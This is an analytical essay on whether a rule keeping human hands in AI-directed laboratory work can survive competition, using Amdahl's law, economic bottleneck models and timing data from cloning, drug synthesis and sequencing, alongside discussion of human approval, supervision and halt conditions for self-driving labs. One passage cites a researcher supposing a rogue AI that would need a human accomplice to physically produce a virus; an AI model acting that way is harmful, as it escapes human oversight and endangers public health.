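# Human laboratory work as the limit on AI-directed science, and the pressure to automate it

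## AI that designs experiments and people who carry them out

In AI-directed science, an AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. That leaves the physical work of measuring liquids, moving tubes, heating samples and growing cells. Where people do this work, the pace of research depends largely on their hours, because an AI can propose experiments far faster than people can carry them out. Some people see this slowness as a safeguard, since nothing happens in the laboratory unless a person does it. Others see it as a bottleneck and are building machines to remove it.

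*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first AI control of laboratory equipment to 1990, well before today's language models. King also describes Adam, a robot from the 2000s that generated hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and updated the probability of each hypothesis. In an automated laboratory, machines carry out most physical steps, whether a person or an AI chooses the experiments. King calls a laboratory "self-driving" when software also chooses the experiments and interprets the results.

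### One research cycle at the bench

A research cycle is one round of designing an experiment, carrying it out, analysing the result and choosing the next one. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a simple case. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether the model GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, the routine job of joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. The test involved joining a gene for a fluorescent protein to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A protocol was considered better if more bacterial colonies grew on the plate.

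In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction. Scientists carried them out, counted the colonies and uploaded the counts, and GPT-5 used the best results to propose the next batch. The scientists tested 44 reactions over five rounds and, apart from clarifying questions, contributed no ideas. With the same amount of DNA, the best reaction, combined with a separate improvement to the step that gets DNA into the cells, yielded 79 times as many verified clones as the standard protocol.

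New England Biolabs, which makes the reaction kit, publishes bench instructions for both halves of the job: NEB (2014) covers the joining reaction and NEB the transfer into bacteria. Set against OpenAI's division of labour, one cycle looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who or what does it | Fixed wait |
|---|---|---|
| Propose 8–10 reactions | AI | none |
| Mix DNA, enzymes and water on ice | Person | none |
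| Hold at 50°C | Heating machine | 30 minutes in OpenAI's baseline |
| Add the product to thawed cells, leave on ice | Person, then nobody | 30 minutes |
| Heat shock at 42°C, then back on ice | Person | 30 seconds, then 2 minutes |
| Add growth medium, shake at 37°C | Person, then incubator | 60 minutes |
| Spread on plates, grow at 37°C | Person, then incubator | Overnight |
| Count colonies, upload the data | Person | none |
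| Compare results, choose the next batch | AI | none |

Hands-on time is the part of a cycle in which a person must be physically working, here the mixing, spreading and counting. Waiting time is the part set by growth, reaction, measurement or delivery, which working faster does not shorten. The fixed waits on the first day add up to about two hours, and the overnight growth takes much longer. Delivery also caused a delay when GPT-5 specified a reagent that the laboratory did not have in stock, and the scientists pushed that reaction to a later round. The shortest waits, such as a 30-second heat shock, really belong to hands-on time because they are too short for a person to leave the bench.

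Cycle time is how long one research cycle takes, which OpenAI puts at one to two days for this experiment. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per week or month, including those run in parallel. If the rounds ran back to back at two days each, the 44 reactions took ten days, or about 31 a week. A second technician could double throughput by preparing twice as many tubes per round, but cycle time would not change because the bacteria would still need to grow overnight.

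Which of these numbers matters depends on how the AI is searching. GPT-5 improved the joining reaction in rounds, seeing the results of one before it proposed the next, so cycle time limited how quickly the protocol could improve. For the transfer into cells, it proposed 13 protocols at once and the scientists kept the best, so throughput mattered. Higher throughput also makes results more reliable by allowing repeat measurements. Each reaction in the first screen was measured only once, and many of the gains shrank when the scientists retested the top eight.

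The AI's steps in the table take little time, but its designs can be wrong. According to *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology tests for AI systems, scores on an older set of cloning questions have risen past human level. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) is a harder test, which asks for the right DNA construct and a workable way to build it from the available materials. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% and left 14 of 50 tasks unsolved after ten attempts each. Many failures came from steps that were incompatible with one another. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes of the AI's time and a day or two of the laboratory's.

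### The human-execution rule and two weaker arrangements

A human-execution rule requires people, not robots, to carry out the physical steps of experiments an AI has designed. Taken literally, the rule would ban even incubators, so a workable version has to let machines hold a temperature or take a reading, while a person handles the material in between and starts each step.

Most proposals for keeping people involved don't require them to carry out the experiments. Robots do that, while a person either approves each experiment beforehand (approval) or watches and can stop the robots (supervision). Both arrangements appear in the discussion of AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) collects reactions to it in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. The synthetic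 biologist Julius Lucks objected that once the operation is set up, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, answered with a combination of approval and supervision, saying that such a laboratory would need explicit authorization by humans and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, calls for reliable override, screening and audit, and GovAI, a research organisation, wants *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* to include conditions under which a self-driving laboratory must halt. The title of an article by Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that supervision can already be quite remote.

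The arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under supervision, the experiment continues. Under approval, it never starts, but one signature can authorize hundreds of experiments, and the person signing has read a plan without handling any material. Under the human-execution rule, no step happens until someone carries it out.

The rule ensures that a person at every step can see what is happening and refuse to go on. It also limits the pace, since an AI cannot run more experiments than people can carry out. The limit on pace works whatever the person's training, but the value of having someone watch depends on it. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that the scientists most likely to rely on an AI's judgment about cloning have the least bench experience and are the least able to catch its errors. A novice who follows a protocol line by line may see every step without understanding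 what is happening.

### People at the bench by circumstance

People do most of this work today, often because they are better at it, so their role is no evidence that anybody chose it as a safeguard. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) found people more efficient and reliable than AI for physical tasks, and cited touch, smell and a feel for the particular room. In OpenAI's project, Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails built a robot to perform the cloning protocol. It reproduced the relative gain from an improved protocol fairly well (2.13-fold, against 2.39-fold by hand), but its plates had about a tenth as many colonies as those prepared by hand. AutoDNA, nearly a year later, still relied on people to prepare reagents, restock supplies and deal with a few equipment failures. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues more generally that AI agents plan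 well but still struggle with handling and troubleshooting at the bench.

When people carry out AI-designed experiments only because they are better at the work than robots, the arrangement can end without anyone deciding to end it. Robots get better or cheaper, and one laboratory after another buys them. A rule requiring people to carry out the experiments forbids nothing that anyone wants to do while people are still better at the work, so laboratories give up nothing by adopting it. The rule starts to constrain them when robots become the better choice, and that is also when they will start to object to it.

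As of December 2026, no law, funder or company with such a rule has been found. The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, including when the design came from a computer, and requires outside review of borderline proposals. It also provides for a group of agencies to monitor advances in AI and biology, but has no provision on whether a person or a robot must carry out the experiments. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, reports no broad federal AI law, and no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond a programme for certain listed agents and toxins. The newest measure it describes, from 5 November, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both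 the customer and the sequence. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but the Act still covers other AI systems that researchers use.

Some funder's grant terms or a company's internal rules could still contain a clause of this kind, but companies' public actions suggest otherwise. OpenAI has also connected GPT-5 directly to the robotic laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* describes a path to a world where scientists can "retire their pipettes".

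### Hands as a barrier, or people as the ones who set goals

The closest thing to a case for the rule comes from research on biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate misuse of biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts hands-on skill, which is hard to acquire outside professional laboratories, among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and warns that AI combined with automated laboratories may let people bypass it. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review experiments on how much AI helps novices. In one randomized study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, on tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the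 internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly, and they cite one analysis that argues the need for hands-on skill is an overstated barrier. Still, the evidence they review favours the view that AI has so far helped much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

This only partly supports the human-execution rule. Novices fail at the bench because they lack skill, but a technician in a legitimate laboratory has that skill, so the protection there depends on the technician noticing something wrong and refusing. The studies of novices did not test whether technicians would do so.

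Other researchers want people to set the goals and machines to do the work. Le Cong, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the company LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the arrangement is like a self-driving car, in which people choose the destination but "we do not need humans to always execute the driving". *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which people also verify results and govern high-consequence decisions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for explicit, logged human authority over goals, scope and ambiguous outcomes. King also favours automation, but warns that it could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

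Cong rates the risk of an AI physically producing a virus as fairly low, partly because a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice for the physical steps. Better laboratory robots would remove that safeguard, but the manufacturing regulations and inspections that Cong also cites would remain.

### The argument that the rule will not last

Suppose a laboratory, a company or a country adopted the human-execution rule anyway. The argument that it would not survive has four premises:

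1. Design has become fast. An AI can propose and analyse experiments in far less time than people need to carry them out.
2. Hands-on work now dominates the cycle. Most of the remaining cycle time is people working, and comparatively little is waiting time.
3. Machines can remove it. Automated laboratories can do the same steps about as well, at a price competitors will pay.
4. Competitors gain by removing it. Whoever drops the rule gets results sooner, and getting them sooner is worth a lot.

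The conclusion is that competitors will abandon the rule or never adopt it. *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026), from the US government laboratory PNNL, already states the argument's premise that experiments have to keep up with AI if science is to benefit from its speed.

The slowdown caused by the rule connects the premises. It is defined as cycle time with human execution divided by cycle time with the best available automation. A slowdown of 1 means the rule adds no time, and a slowdown of 2 means a rival without the rule finishes two cycles for every one completed under it. The cloning experiment gives some reason to doubt that the slowdown is always large, since a robot also has to wait overnight for the bacteria to grow. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the remaining parts allow. But the ratio doesn't measure throughput,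 and a robot that works through the night and the weekend could complete many more experiments even where each cycle takes about as long as before.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A rule that slows everyone equally gives nobody a lead, and a rule with real disadvantages can survive if someone can enforce it. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that nobody will be able to hold all the serious competitors to the rule at once.

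## How Amdahl's law applies to a research cycle

How much a human-execution rule slows research depends on how much of the cycle an AI can shorten. Computer designers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some hoped to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued that the gain would be smaller than they expected. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and these apparently had to run one after another, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would leave 20% of the original time, so the whole job could run at most five times faster. Cutting it to a third would raise that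 limit only to about seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper contains no formula, but the one that now carries Amdahl's name follows directly. Let a job take one unit of time, and let some improvement make a share p of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the improved share now takes p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

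speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p). If the improvement affects half of the job, the speedup cannot exceed 2, however large s is.

### A cycle of 20 days

In a hypothetical 20-day research cycle, people spend 10 days on design and analysis, 6 days on bench work, and 4 days waiting for cells to grow or deliveries to arrive. An AI then makes design and analysis 100 times faster, and later robots make the bench work 10 times faster.

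| Days per cycle | People do everything | AI designs, people execute | AI designs, robots execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and analysis | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hands-on time | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Waiting time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cycle time | 20 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

The AI shortens the cycle to 10.1 days, a speedup of 1.98. An AI that designed experiments instantly would save only another tenth of a day. Hands-on work takes as long as before, so its share of the cycle rises from 30% to 59%.

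With robots, the cycle takes 4.7 days, so the rule slows it by a factor of 10.1/4.7, or about 2.15. A competitor with robots completes 15 cycles in the time a laboratory bound by the rule takes to complete 7.

The same robots would have sped up the cycle by a smaller factor before the AI arrived. With people still taking 10 days over design, robots would have shortened the cycle from 20 days to 14.6, so the rule would have made the cycle 1.37 times as long as it would be with robots. Faster design therefore makes the rule slow the cycle proportionally more, even if the robots do not improve.

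The 4 days of waiting cap the total speedup at fivefold, since even instant design and handling would leave a 4-day cycle. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists other such limits, including the maximum growth rate of cells and the speed of enzymes.

Write D for design and analysis time, H for hands-on time, W for waiting time and r for how many times faster the robots do the hands-on work. Then

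cost of the rule = (D + H + W) / (D + H/r + W)

A fast AI brings D close to zero. If the robots are also very fast, the formula reduces to 1 + H/W, so the speedup depends on the ratio of hands-on time to waiting time. The next table splits the same 10 days of laboratory time between the two in three ways, again assuming that design takes 0.1 days and robots work 10 times faster than people.

| Hands-on days | Waiting days | Cycle with people | Cycle with robots | Cost of the rule | Cost if robots were instant |
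|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 2.15 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.0 | 5 | 9 |

A laboratory bound by the rule takes 10.1 days per cycle in every row. If 8 of those days are spent waiting, a competitor gains little time, however good its robots are. The competitor runs five cycles for each of the laboratory's when hands-on work takes 9 days, and better robots would widen that gap.

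If some cells are ready at two in the morning and nobody comes in until nine, those seven hours of waiting count as hands-on time in the formula, because a robot working through the night would remove them. Human decisions that remain after automation reduce the factor by which the rule lengthens a cycle. According to *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-run laboratories, a person in a self-driving laboratory still decides whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative. If that approval takes a day with or without robots, the cycles in the main example become 11.1 days with the rule and 5.7 days without it, and the factor falls to 1.95.

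Hiring more technicians can reduce the slowdown from the rule further. If the 6 days of bench work consist of preparing hundreds of separate samples, three technicians can do it in 2 days, which shortens the human cycle to 6.1 days and reduces the slowdown to a factor of 1.3. Hiring doesn't help if the 6 days are one long chain of steps on the same sample. The possible gain from hiring is one reason to be careful with reported gains from automation. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* warns that these depend on whether the comparison is with ordinary human work or with an already optimized laboratory.

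### Many experiments at once

The main theoretical objection to applying Amdahl's law to research is that the law concerns steps that must be done in sequence, while a laboratory can run many experiments in parallel. Gustafson raised this objection for computers in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). Three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors, although 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would allow a speedup of only about 110 to 200 times.

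The explanation is that people with a bigger computer rarely run the same job on it. They run a bigger job, such as a simulation with a finer grid, in about the same time. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while serial chores such as loading the program stay about the same size. If the serial part takes a share s′ of the running time on a machine with N processors, then

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

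The speedup in Gustafson's formula keeps rising as N rises. Amdahl's formula describes how much sooner the same job finishes, while Gustafson's describes how much more work fits into the same time. In a laboratory, the first corresponds to cycle time and the second to throughput.

Waiting time is especially easy to share among projects, since an incubator can grow a hundred plates overnight as easily as one. A laboratory that staggers many projects can keep its technicians busy on one while the cells for another grow, so the 4 days of waiting in the main example no longer limit its output. Output depends instead on how much technician or robot time is available. Each cycle needs 6 days of a technician's work or 0.6 days of a robot's, so one robot does the work of ten technicians, regardless of how long the cells take to grow.

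For throughput, the cost of the rule is therefore mainly wages. A rich laboratory could keep the rule and match a competitor's output by hiring, if it could find enough skilled people.

### When a batch can replace a series of short cycles

Running many experiments at once can make up for slow cycles when the choice of each experiment doesn't depend on the results of the others. *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) applies this idea to Bayesian optimization, in which software uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next experiment. The software batches the experiments it would probably have chosen whatever the earlier ones showed, and delays those that depend on a pending result. Testing a library of known compounds against a protein can be done in a batch, but working out why an experiment failed usually can't, because the right follow-up depends on what the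 last test showed.

How much does a search lose by working in batches? Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, measured this in simulated drug screening. They used existing data on ten biological targets, each with more than 100,000 candidate compounds, of which fewer than 1.5% were active. The software could test 500 compounds and had to find as many active ones as possible. These are the averages for the best method at each batch size:

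| Compounds per round | Rounds | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 295 |
| 5 | 100 | 301 |
| 50 | 10 | 281 |
| 100 | 5 | 264 |

Cutting the number of rounds from 500 to 10 lost less than 5% of the active compounds. A simpler method, which always picked the compounds that looked most likely to be active at the time, lost more. It found 270 active compounds with single tests and 208 with batches of 100. A better method of choosing compounds can therefore make up for some of the slowness of lab work.

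To combine these results with the 20-day example, suppose each round takes one cycle and the laboratory bound by the rule has enough staff to prepare the larger batches. In about 50 days, its people complete five rounds of 100 compounds and find 264 active ones. The laboratory with robots completes ten rounds of 50 and finds 281. The human cycle is more than twice as long, but the people find only about 6% fewer active compounds.

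Batching hurts other searches far more. Jiang and colleagues also constructed a problem in which each result helps locate a large group of hits. A search that tests one candidate at a time can use each result to choose the next test, but a batch search wastes most of its tests on wrong paths. They proved that, for a fixed total number of tests, the best one-at-a-time search can beat the best batch search on such problems by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the batch size.

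Many real problems probably lie somewhere between a compound library and a treasure hunt. *tidyHEBO* (2026) reports benchmark results for an optimization program of the same name. Compared with choosing one experiment at a time, the program's median score was 9% worse when it could choose up to 2 at once, 10% worse with up to 4, 25% worse with up to 8 and 34% worse with up to 16. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), by contrast, an AI system that analysed cancer data in batches of five completed 500 analyses in the roughly eight hours that 100 had taken in sequence, with no visible loss of surprising findings. Those analyses ran entirely on computers, so the result is evidence about the logic of the search but tells us little about laboratory work.

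*Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) explains that if software picks the candidates with the highest individual scores, it may fill a batch with near-duplicates. One remedy is to lower the score of any candidate close to one already in the batch. Also, if the software waits for the whole batch to finish before choosing again, the slowest experiment sets the cycle time for all of them.

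A chain of discoveries is the hardest work to run in parallel. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people share with AI and argues that each breakthrough depends on understanding the previous one. Extra AI agents can solve more routine problems in the same time, as Gustafson's reply suggests, but they do not shorten the chain. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is serial insight, the maximum speedup is tenfold. These percentages are assumptions, and Liang counts only mental effort, treating laboratory work and waiting as a separate delay. A rule requiring humans to carry out laboratory work would lengthen every step that involves an experiment, and hiring more people to start other chains would not make up for the delay within this one.

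### Moving money to the bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the remaining work as given. In practice, a laboratory that saves money on design can spend it on the bench. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds this into an economic model with three main quantities:

- γ is the share of research tasks that machines do.
- M is how productive the machines are at those tasks.
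- θ measures how far progress depends on the worst-performed tasks. It is negative, and bottlenecks get stronger as it falls further below zero.

The rate of progress depends on a kind of average over all tasks:

progress ∝ [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

With θ = 1 this would be an ordinary average, and great success at one task could make up for failure at another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count most. As θ goes to minus infinity, only the lowest value counts. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

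Now let M grow without limit. The gain over research done entirely by people is

gain = (1 − γ)^((1 − θ)/θ)

This is the product of two effects. If each remaining human task keeps its old budget, progress rises by a factor of (1 − γ)^(1/θ), because the machine tasks' unlimited output vanishes from the average when raised to a negative power. But the machines cost almost nothing for what they produce, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining share 1 − γ. Each human task then gets 1/(1 − γ) times as much money as before, which raises progress by a further factor of 1/(1 − γ).

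At θ = −1, the combined gain is 1/(1 − γ)². As θ goes to minus infinity, the gain approaches Amdahl's ceiling of 1/(1 − γ).

| Share of tasks automated | Amdahl's ceiling | Gain at θ = −1 when money can move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Benjamin Jones describes Amdahl's law as the case θ = −1, which is the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean gives Amdahl's ceiling when each task keeps its original resources. If money can move between tasks, the gain is limited to the same level only if the bottleneck is absolute, with θ at minus infinity.

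The formula also agrees with the paper's worked cases, in which machines initially account for a third of research spending. At θ = −1 and with unlimited machine productivity, the gain is 1/(⅔ρ)², where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people keep. If AI takes over 90% of these tasks, progress can be up to 225 times faster, and if it takes over 25%, up to 4 times. If machines initially account for none of the spending, the ⅔ becomes 1 and ρ becomes 1 − γ, which gives the formula above.

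If AI took over no more human tasks but every existing research machine became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If only half of the machine tasks improved this way, because equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges does the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

To estimate how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Benjamin Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median field. That study compared the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. A second argument for strong bottlenecks is that computers have made some research tasks, such as statistical regressions, enormously faster, but the fields that use them have not progressed comparably faster.

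In the model, at θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, however good it is at them. In a field where bench work made up more than about half of those tasks, the human-execution rule would prevent a tenfold acceleration.

The rule still substantially reduces progress when a laboratory can reallocate money, because a laboratory with robots can reallocate its savings too. If we treat the days in the 20-day example as shares of cost and the speedups as gains per dollar, and set θ at −1, the rule reduces progress per dollar by a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of 2.15 when measured in days. This calculation assumes that spending more can shorten waits, which is reasonable for time on a busy instrument but wrong for growing cells. Amdahl's law remains the better guide to the length of a cycle, while Jones's model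 is more useful for estimating how much research a given budget can buy.

### Weak links across the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole US economy. They call tasks "weak links" when everything else depends on them, so that total output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

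(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = ½, the formula reduces to Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1 − s). Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by 50% at σ = ½, and by less than 20% at their preferred value of 0.3.

In one historical calculation, they ask what would have happened if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. They estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. Similarly, under the human-execution rule, AI and instruments could keep improving but could never take over the handling of samples.

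The imagined freeze covers every task in the business sector, so the 87% is not a forecast for the rule. The figure is also fragile, because it relies on a language model's estimate of how fast businesses had automated their tasks, and it falls to 57% when σ is set at 0.1. Still, the calculation suggests that a fixed boundary between human and machine work becomes a greater constraint the longer it stays in place, because the machines keep improving at their share of the work.

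In their projections, weak links delay rapid growth for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and eventually explodes, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that the model spreads the benefit of new ideas across all tasks, whereas firms have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The 20-day example supports this objection. After the AI sped up design, the speedup available from the same robots rose from 1.37 to 2.15, so a laboratory would have more reason to pay for them and an engineering company more reason to improve them. Coey admits that suggesting changes to the model is much easier than building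 one that includes them.

A second critic, Bayesian Investor, expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). On that forecast, weak links would still limit growth after 2030, but most of them would no longer involve human labour. In a laboratory, the waiting time would remain, and so would any work that rules still reserved for people.

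## Whether hands-on work is what holds experiments up

The argument that competition will remove the human-execution rule assumes that hands-on work takes up most of the research cycle once an AI does the design. Published time measurements support this assumption for some kinds of laboratory work and contradict it for others. They also show that samples spend considerable time waiting for someone to work on them.

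### Making and testing new drug molecules

Medicinal chemists look for potential drugs by designing a molecule, making it, testing it, analysing the result and starting again. *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI*, a blog essay that draws on figures from AstraZeneca and other companies, gives a typical cycle of 35 days: 2 for design, 21 for making, 10 for testing and 2 for analysis. Using AI to make design 100 times faster would shorten the cycle by about 6%, while doubling the speed of making and testing would shorten it by 44%.

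*Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* (2025) calls synthesis a significant bottleneck, especially for complex molecules. Coley (2026) similarly argues in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* that the field has plenty of ideas but struggles to make and test them. He notes that many molecules take months or years to synthesize.

But hands-on work takes up only part of the 31 days of making and testing. A new molecule takes about six reaction steps on average, according to *Query Matters*, and even a day per step is optimistic for unfamiliar chemistry. A chemist weighs and mixes for part of that day, and a flask may stir by itself for the rest. In purification, machines already separate the product from the rest of the mixture with little help, but TTP's *Addressing purification bottlenecks for drug discovery* points out that chemists can still spend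 a lot of time preparing samples, drying the separated portions and carrying material between instruments.

The hands-on share of the 31 days is therefore uncertain, and it matters a lot. The table shows results for three possible shares, assuming that robots work ten times faster than people and that AI cuts design and analysis time to almost nothing.

| Hands-on share of making and testing | Cycle with people | Cycle with robots | Cost of the rule |
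|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 days | 24 days | 1.3 |
| 50% | 31 days | 17 days | 1.8 |
| 75% | 31 days | 10 days | 3.1 |

AstraZeneca hopes to get a full cycle below five days with its iLab project. If it succeeded and a laboratory bound by the rule still took 31 days, that laboratory's cycle would be more than six times as long.

A laboratory can get below 31 days without replacing its people, though. Allen and Wigglesworth (2009), in *Innovation Leading the Way*, followed compounds from the chemists who made them to the scientists who tested them. The process took days but included only 11 minutes of useful work. After a computer simulation of the queues and some minor changes, two drug programmes could turn solid compounds into plates ready for testing in under four hours and get test results the same working day. Robots would also have removed much of that queueing, so comparing them with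 the original process would have made a delay caused mostly by poor organisation look like a result of manual work.

Changes in method can save time as well. A company expert says in Biocompare's *How Direct-to-Biology Is Accelerating Drug Discovery* that a conventional set of 48 compounds takes two to four weeks to go from synthesis to test results. Direct-to-biology, which tests the reaction mixture without purifying it first, can process a 384-well plate in under two weeks.

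### Hands-on hours in common protocols

Sequencing offers better measurements, because hospitals and service laboratories time their work closely. Before a machine can read DNA, someone has to turn it into a "library" of short, labelled fragments. The table compares manual and automated versions of three jobs. The general DNA protocol comes from *Implementing laboratory automation for next-generation sequencing*, and the tumour test comes from *Clinical Implementation of a High-Throughput Automated Comprehensive Genomic Profiling Test* (Ball, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2024). The blood test, which identifies bacteria in patients with suspected sepsis, comes from *Rapid Nanopore Sequencing of Positive Blood Cultures Using Automated Benzyl-Alcohol Extraction*.

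| Job | Hands-on, manual | Total, manual | Hands-on, automated | Total, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General DNA libraries, 8 samples | about 3 h | about 3 h | 0.5 h | about 3 h |
| Tumour libraries, batch of 32 | 8 h | 22 h | 5 h | 23 h |
| Tumour libraries, batch of 96 | 23 h | 42.5 h | 6 h | 24 h |
| Bacteria in blood, sample to answer | about 70 min | over 9 h | under 5 min | under 8 h |

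Automation reduces hands-on time in every row, but it shortens the total time much less. The general protocol takes three hours either way. In the blood test, a robot removes nearly all the handling, but the result arrives only about an hour sooner because the sequencer still runs for six hours.

The large tumour batch looks like the exception, with a 1.7-fold reduction in total time, apparently because the manual total of 42.5 hours adds together three people's separate batches. In Ball and colleagues' breakdown, each manual step takes exactly three times as long for the large batch as for the small one, and the large batch needs three technicians. If the three worked side by side, they would finish in about the time of one small batch, which the paper gives as 22 hours, although its own step times suggest nearer 14. The robot takes 24 hours, so on this reading it replaces two technicians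 but saves no time.

Cloning lies in between. It takes up to a week by hand, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. In *Slowpoke*, Malcı, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a low-cost robot to attempt 62 plasmids in under four days, with 18.6 hours of human work, or 18 minutes per plasmid. About half of those hours went on storing strains and purifying DNA, which the robot did not do. Seven of the plasmids failed, all with the same gene. When the researchers repeated them by hand, two failed again and three produced bacteria that grew too poorly to use, probably because the gene product was toxic to the bacteria.

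How much time an experiment would save by automating hands-on work can depend on the instrument. *Performance and practicality of 16S nanopore sequencing for routine bacterial identification* compares two ways to identify bacteria in 24 samples. With an Illumina machine, preparation takes 7 hours and sequencing takes 43. With a nanopore device, which reads DNA as it passes through a tiny hole, preparation takes 5 hours and sequencing takes 2. Both need another half hour of analysis. If a robot could do the preparation instantly, the Illumina route would be 1.16 times as fast and the nanopore route 3 times as fast. Those are upper limits, because preparation includes some machine time that replacing the hands-on work wouldn't remove. In *Evaluation of Oxford Nanopore Technologies workflows for genomic epidemiology*, hands-on work made up 1.5 of the 2.7 hours needed to prepare four samples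 for the Illumina machine.

So the rule holds research back more when instruments improve, for the same reason that it does when design gets faster. Faster-growing organisms would have a similar effect. *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, and McCarty suggests replacing it with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. A laboratory that made the switch would wait less for its cultures, and its technicians' work would take up a larger share of the cycle.

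### Cells, mice and patients

In much of biology, a robot could do little to shorten the waiting. Kylie Belchamber, a researcher answering school students' questions in I'm Scientist's *What types of science do you do at work?* (2016), spent about three hours processing a blood sample and then grew the cells for 12 days before experimenting on them. A robot that processed the blood instantly would cut this stage from about 291 hours to 288, so requiring a person to do the work would slow it by about 1%. The experiment afterwards would add more handling, but the handling would have to take days before a robot could save a large share of the total time.

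Research on ageing is slower still. Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, and researchers testing whether a drug extends the animals' lives have to wait for them to die. Someone must feed, weigh and inject the mice throughout, but using a robot for this work would not make them age faster. The rule would add to the study's wage bill but hardly delay its results, unless researchers found an early sign of ageing that they could measure instead of lifespan.

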